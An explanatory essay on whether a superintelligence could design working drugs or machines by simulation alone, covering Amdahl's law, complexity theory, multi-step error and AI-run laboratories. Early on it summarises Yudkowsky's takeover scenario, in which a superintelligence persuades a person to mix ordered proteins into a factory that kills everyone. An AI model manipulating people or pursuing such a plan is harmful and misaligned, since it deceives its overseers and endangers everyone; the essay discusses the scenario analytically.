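Computer chips apply the same principle billions of times per second. Heat makes the voltages in a chip fluctuate, but each logic gate pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards the value for 0 or 1 before passing it on. A program can therefore run for days and give the same answer each time, even though nobody could predict the path of a single electron in the chip.

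Engineers can sometimes stabilize a chaotic system from outside. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, which normally swings chaotically but can be held upright by shaking it at a high frequency. The post also argues that the reasoning used to infer a ceiling on intelligence from chaos would equally imply that humans can't plan. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage over us, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, which nobody has done.

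## Could a superintelligence replace experiments with simulation?

Some people claim that a superintelligence could simulate the world well enough to design a new drug, material or machine that works the first time, without any experiments. A weaker claim, which most objections to the strong one don't refute, is that it would still need experiments, but far fewer than human scientists do.

A commenter on *Contra EY*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AGI (an AI with general abilities like a human's) would need no real-world research if it could simulate physical systems perfectly. If its simulations fell below some high standard, it would need people to run experiments, which would take time. The commenter thinks good enough simulation may be possible because physicists already know the relevant laws, and in 20 years an AGI might have better programs and enormous computing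 power.

The post is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In a scenario he described in 2022, a superintelligence emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the proteins. They form a microscopic factory whose products eventually kill everyone. He added that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers, but that "one hears less of this after the advent of AlphaFold 2".

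Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't mention simulation, but *Contra EY* argues that it relies on something close to the strong claim, because the factory has to work without much trial and error. AlphaFold gives that claim only limited support. It showed that predicting a protein's shape doesn't take a planet-sized computer, but it learned from measured structures, and a protein's shape is only part of what an engineer would need to know to build a machine from the protein.

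### Trading experiments for thought

The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the weak claim. Its page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* concedes that even a civilization of brilliant, fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast.

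Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the time in a research project is spent thinking and half is spent waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human finishes the project just under twice as fast. To finish much sooner than that, it has to spend less time waiting for experiments.

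If Anyone Builds It lists several ways a better thinker could spend less time on experiments. Such a thinker might notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many cheap, unreliable tests side by side. It could combine several tests into one whose results are harder to interpret, which is worthwhile if the extra thinking takes little effort.

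Pooled testing shows how well the last of these can work. Suppose one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium. A chemist could test them one at a time, or could do this:

1. Number the chemicals from 0 to 999 and write each number in binary, with ten digits.
2. Prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on.
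3. Test all ten mixtures at once. The ones that kill the bacterium spell out the number of the chemical.

If mixtures 1, 4, 6 and 7 work, the working chemical's number is 1001011000 in binary, which is 600. The method takes ten tests instead of a thousand, but each mixture contains about 500 chemicals, and it assumes that they don't react with each other and that only one of them works.

Ten tests is also the minimum, because a yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of possibilities. However intelligent the experimenter is, finding one candidate among a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten such tests, and finding one among a trillion takes about 40. The weak claim can still be true under this limit, because laboratories usually run far more tests than the minimum, and many tests return much more than a yes or no.

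Another suggestion is to skip a test by building a device that works whichever of the ten best guesses is right. This is practical for one uncertain question, but six such questions have a million combinations of answers. If the device can handle each question separately, it needs only 60 provisions, but if the answers interact, it may need a different design for each combination.

If Anyone Builds It also uses Einstein as an example. It argues that the eight-year wait to test general relativity on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919, held up no real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. However, Einstein completed the theory in 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he had published a prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight that was half the correct value. He found the mistake by thinking,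 which supports the book's argument, but anyone who had trusted his reasoning in 1911 would have been wrong by a factor of two. The evidence from Mercury also came from many decades of observation.

The same source cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that clever people can speed up experiments, but the researchers still had to read the DNA, so it isn't evidence that people can do without experiments.

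*Contra EY* notes that Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. US regulators authorized the vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after the sequence became public. Even if Moderna had designed and manufactured the first batch instantly, it would have saved only about an eighth of those eleven months. Much of the rest went into trials, including one with 30,000 volunteers.

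A fine-grained simulation that replaced such a trial would have to include human bodies. A 70-kilogram person contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, compared with 10¹¹ in the bacterium discussed earlier. At the same rate per atom, simulating one person for one hour would take about 10⁴⁹ operations. A coarse-grained model could take far fewer operations, but someone would first have to measure how the immune system responds.

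### Does efficient simulation require P = NP?

*Contra EY* also relies on a comment by the LessWrong user anonymousaisafety. According to the comment, an AI could replace experiments with simulation only if physical systems were computable and the AI could simulate them efficiently. The second condition supposedly requires that P = NP, unless the AI's problems are for some reason not NP-hard. *Contra EY* describes both conditions as unreasonable.

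The P = NP condition is wrong as stated, because P = NP isn't necessary for efficient simulation and isn't known to be sufficient. Simulating how a quantum system changes over time is a BQP problem, so a large enough quantum computer could do it in polynomial time even if P and NP differ. For an ordinary computer, the general question is whether BQP equals BPP, and as far as anyone knows, a proof that P = NP wouldn't settle it.

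Another commenter in the same discussion has a more accurate version. If a superintelligence proved that BQP is larger than BPP, it would have proved that no one, however intelligent, could efficiently simulate every quantum computation on a classical computer. But the proof would not show whether a particular protein is hard to simulate.

NP-hardness matters when the AI is searching for something, such as the lowest-energy state of a disordered magnet or the best of an enormous number of designs. Even then, the AI may not need the best solution. Evolution produced useful enzymes without finding the best enzyme for each reaction.

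anonymousaisafety does consider quantum computers, and points out that an AI that depended on them couldn't use the world's ordinary data centres for its simulations. This is a fair point, because nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough for the calculations that chemists have in mind. The comment is less convincing when it gives the chaotic motion of several bodies under gravity as an example of something that may not be computable. As with the pinball, the usual difficulty with chaos is measuring the starting state precisely enough.

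The rest of the comment makes a better argument that doesn't depend on P = NP. Circuit simulations divide time into steps, and shorter steps make them more accurate but slower. Engineers therefore use fast simulations while designing a circuit and slow ones before sending it to a factory. The comment's example is an AI tool from Nvidia that reduced a three-hour calculation to three seconds, with 94 percent accuracy. Such a tool is a great help in everyday work, but an engineer would still want the slow calculation before paying for a chip that takes weeks or months to manufacture. anonymousaisafety concludes that AI will find good solutions remarkably fast without removing the need for experiments, which is compatible with the weak claim.

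### How far approximations can go

The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to such arguments that complexity theory mostly describes exact solutions to the worst cases. Its main example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The problem is NP-hard, yet programs have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 cities around the world, they have found a route at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one. The essay also quotes Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

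This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks NP-hardness makes superintelligence harmless, but it gives less reason to think simulation can replace an experiment. An error of 0.0474 percent is negligible for a delivery company but usually too large for a chemist. The estimated ground-state energy of the larger FeMoco model is about −22,140 hartrees, so an error of that size would be about 10 hartrees, or 6,600 times the error chemists aim for. Most of the error may cancel when they subtract one energy from another, but only if it is nearly the same in both.

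People can also check the world tour more closely than the energy of FeMoco. Programs can calculate a lower limit on the length of any route, so mathematicians know that the world tour is close to the shortest possible. For FeMoco, the best strict lower limit is far too low to confirm the estimated energy.

More computing power would help by an amount that depends on the method. The essay quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who notes that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, and that the subject is still hard. With a trillion times more computing:

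- A method whose cost grows as N³, like standard DFT, can treat a system 10,000 times larger.
- A method whose cost grows as N⁷, like the popular version of coupled cluster theory, can treat a system about 52 times larger.
- A brute-force method whose cost doubles with each particle can treat about 40 more particles.

So a superintelligence would gain more from a better method than from a bigger computer. Local versions of coupled cluster theory have already produced this kind of gain.

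Nobody can rule out further improvements of this kind. Few useful lower limits are known on how much computing a practical chemistry problem takes, and chemists have worked on these methods for less than a century. But a superintelligence can find a better method only if one exists for the problem at hand. For any problem and any amount of computing, there is some best achievable accuracy, and it may not be good enough.

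Success on one prediction problem is weak evidence about another. AlphaFold's accuracy on protein structures doesn't show that band gaps will soon be equally easy to predict, because the two problems depend on different physics. The new calculations on FeMoco are better evidence of what cleverness can do, though they built on decades of earlier research.

### Plans with many steps

Errors become more serious when a plan depends on many predictions. *Contra EY* divides Yudkowsky's scenario into several engineering tasks, from designing the proteins to designing what the factory will build. The later tasks depend on the earlier ones, so if the first factory differs slightly from the prediction, every calculation about what it can build is based on an incorrect description of the factory.

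Suppose a machine will work only if 50 predictions are all correct, and each has a 94 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the machine has a 4.5 percent chance of working. A commenter on *Contra EY* replies that a good designer would recognize most of the hard cases, avoid relying on them and include backups. Backups alone would raise the chance to 98.9 percent if each of the 50 jobs had three independent mechanisms, any one of which could do the job, and each mechanism had a 94 percent chance of working.

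The reply assumes that the backups fail independently. Simulations often repeat the same mistake because the error comes from the method. The learned potential MACE-MPA-0 misjudged how some molecules stick to surfaces. If a designer had used it to choose three catalysts for such a molecule, all three predictions could have been wrong for the same reason. Using several unrelated methods would help, as it did for FeMoco.

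Experiments deal with this problem with less work. If the designer can test each of the 50 parts as soon as it is finished and replace any that fail, the machine takes about 53 attempts at parts on average. Without intermediate tests, the designer would have to build the complete machine about 22 times on average to get one that works, which means making about 1,100 parts. This assumes that a failed part can be replaced and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. The weak claim is much easier to defend because a few well-timed tests can replace a great deal of accuracy.

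### Where does the simulator come from?

Many useful simulators don't start from the laws of physics. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that people have to collect a lot of data before they can build a realistic simulator. A reader had suggested that an AI could learn about the real world by practising in a simulation, as AlphaZero learned chess. The essay replies that a simulated chess game is a real chess game, but driving a simulated car is a different and probably easier problem than driving on a street.

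The driverless-car company Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. According to Understanding AI, the simulator was as good as it was because Waymo could compare it with those real miles. Even so, the cars had trouble with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers, and simulating an officer properly would require simulating the officer's brain.

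When the essay appeared, Waymo's driverless service didn't yet use freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in late 2025, after a long period of testing on real freeways. It had simulated a thousand miles for every mile it drove, but it still needed the real driving. The example therefore supports the weak claim and counts against the strong one.

The essay also discusses an AI that designs rockets by launching them in a simulation. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the programmer has to decide which details to leave out. Fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, but a simulator that treats the fuel as a solid block will never show this. To include the right details, the programmer has to know how rockets fail, and an engineer who knew that could avoid the failures without the simulator.

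Simulations can reveal behaviour that nobody put in deliberately. A programmer who includes liquid fuel for some other reason may discover that it sloshes, because the equations for fluids already imply this. But simulations can't show the effect of something the programmer left out, such as a part that a supplier made from the wrong alloy.

The argument is therefore strongest for coarse-grained models of complicated systems, such as traffic, companies and whole organisms. It is weaker for a small molecule in a vacuum, because a chemist can write down the Schrödinger equation that describes it without measurements of similar molecules. Chemists still need data when they use approximations, or when they want to know what is in the flask.

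Some tasks fall in between. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill carried over to a real hand, though with significant caveats. If Anyone Builds It also notes that AIs sometimes learn to control robots purely in simulation. A robot trained in an imperfect simulator can still succeed because it keeps observing what happens and can correct its movements. Someone who designs a protein in advance and mixes it in a beaker can make corrections only if they can look at the result and try again.

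### Choosing designs that are easy to simulate

Unlike a scientist who studies nature, an engineer can choose which molecules to work with. One commenter on *Contra EY* argues that this is a big gap in every argument from complexity theory. The AI can design its first machines to be easy to reason about, so hard cases that it never builds don't matter. Another commenter suggests that it could avoid proteins that are hard to predict and use many simple parts instead of a few complicated ones.

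Engineers already use designs whose behavior is easier to predict. Chip designers can ignore individual electrons because each logic gate corrects small errors in voltage. Protein designers often choose compact, regular structures that fold more predictably than many natural proteins. DNA bases pair according to simple rules, which researchers have used to make strands that fold themselves into boxes and other shapes.

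*Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the related point that people can sometimes change a problem instead of solving it as given. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. The essay quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

Safety margins are another way to avoid needing precise predictions. Suppose, as a commenter proposes, that the energy needed to break a bond between two carbon atoms varies by 5 percent depending on the surrounding molecule. A machine could apply 10 percent more energy than the average, which would make it more likely to break the bond but might break other bonds too. A typical carbon-carbon bond takes about 83 kcal/mol to break, so the machine would apply about 91. That is more than it takes to break a typical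 carbon-oxygen bond (about 86) or carbon-nitrogen bond (about 73).

Safety margins work well when adding more of something is safe, as with the thickness of a bridge. They are less useful when a machine has to make one reaction happen and not another. A chemist can direct energy at one bond by holding the molecule in a particular position, as enzymes do, but that position has to be accurate.

This approach assumes that some easily simulated design can do the job. This is true of a box made of DNA. It is less clearly true of a catalyst that turns nitrogen into ammonia at room temperature, because the only enzymes known to do this contain metal clusters like FeMoco, which are hard to simulate. High-temperature superconductors present the same difficulty. Simpler designs may exist that nobody has thought of, but an engineer can't assume so in advance.

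A designer also can't choose the surroundings. A simple, stiff protein may be easy to simulate in pure water, but if it has to work in a human body, it will meet thousands of other kinds of molecules. The designer also has to start with the tools that exist. *Contra EY* quotes anonymousaisafety's point that factories produce specific things and need physical changes to produce anything else. Even with the right machines in place, a new computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make from raw materials. A simulation could help an engineer find a faster process, but someone would then have to build it.

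### Unused information in old experiments

A superintelligence could read every scientific paper ever published. A commenter on *Contra EY* argues that it wouldn't have to calculate all of chemistry from the laws of physics, because it could learn a great deal from experiments people have already done. This is probably right. AlphaFold learned from sequences and structures that were available to everyone, and human biologists had not extracted nearly as much from them.

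Reading old results is still a way of using experiments, so success would support the weak claim. This approach also requires that the results exist. Chemists have published far more about small organic molecules than about, say, microscopic machines made of diamond. Journals rarely publish failed attempts, which would help an AI work out what doesn't work. Some published results are wrong, and an AI that can't repeat an experiment has to guess which ones are right.

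If the AI uses this information to invent a new simulation method, it then needs to know whether the method works in cases without data. Thousands of formulas might fit every published measurement equally well but give different predictions for a new material.

Calculation alone can settle some of these disagreements. If two methods each produce a valid quantum state, the lower of the two energies is closer to the true ground-state energy. The AI can also compare a fast method with a slow, nearly exact one on small molecules. Neither check can show that the fast method remains accurate for a large molecule unlike any of the small ones, or that the real material contains only the atoms in the model.

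### What happens in AI-run laboratories

Existing AI systems are not superintelligent, but researchers already use them to decide which experiments to run. If simulation were close to replacing experiments, laboratories that use AI heavily might need to run very few.

In 2023 a group at Berkeley described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. The group reported that A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, all of them chosen because DFT calculations predicted they should be stable. It tried 355 recipes, about six per target, and only 37 percent produced the intended compound. So even after calculations had predicted that a material should exist, the laboratory had to find out how to make it by trial and error.

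Critics later concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In the predicted crystals, each element had its own positions, but in many of the real samples, two elements probably shared positions at random. If so, about two thirds of the claimed successes were disordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew. The calculations had left out this disorder because including it takes a lot of computation. The robots did run real experiments, but the software that interpreted the measurements also failed to detect the disorder.

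This helps explain why companies with excellent AI models are building laboratories. Periodic Labs started in 2025 with $300 million to build AI scientists and automated laboratories for them. One of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, had worked at Google DeepMind on a project that predicted more than two million new crystal structures. The company argues that the text on the internet is limited, that an AI scientist has to test its ideas against nature, and that its own experiments will provide new data, including the failed results that journals seldom publish. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in the UK.

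The founders of such companies know what simulation can do, so their decisions are some evidence that it can't yet replace experiments, but not evidence about what a much more capable AI could do. A company that sells laboratory automation also has a commercial reason to say that experiments are essential.

AI can even increase the number of experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for a robotic laboratory. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply, using the contents of cells instead of living cells, and the cost fell by 40 percent. Nobody had a simulation that could predict the best mixture, so GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. Because the robots made tests cheap, there was little reason to run only a few.

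The best evidence for the weak claim comes from drug design. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, reported that it made and tested 60 to 200 molecules for each of its programmes between 2021 and 2024, whereas conventional programmes often involve thousands. These are the company's own figures, and it chose which diseases and proteins to work on, so the comparison isn't controlled. But a reduction of this size is hard to explain by the choice of projects alone.

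In 2025, Chai Discovery reported an even larger reduction for antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognize its targets. Laboratories often search for antibodies by screening thousands or millions of them. The company's Chai-2 model designed at most 20 for each of 52 targets. About 16 percent of the designs stuck to their target, and half of the targets had at least one design that worked.

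If every design had had an independent 16 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would have produced at least one success for about 97 percent of the targets. They did so for only 50 percent, so the failures were concentrated on certain targets. This weakens the argument from backups, because when a model is wrong about a target, its twentieth design is likely to fail for the same reason as its first. A biologist couldn't have known which half of the targets would fail without testing the designs.

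A drug must also do more than stick to its target. Insilico used AI to design its most advanced drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. The company still tested it in cells and animals, and then in a trial with 71 patients. The patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, which a faster computer could not have shortened. The group on the highest dose improved on average, but the groups were small, so the company needs a larger trial to find out how well the drug works.
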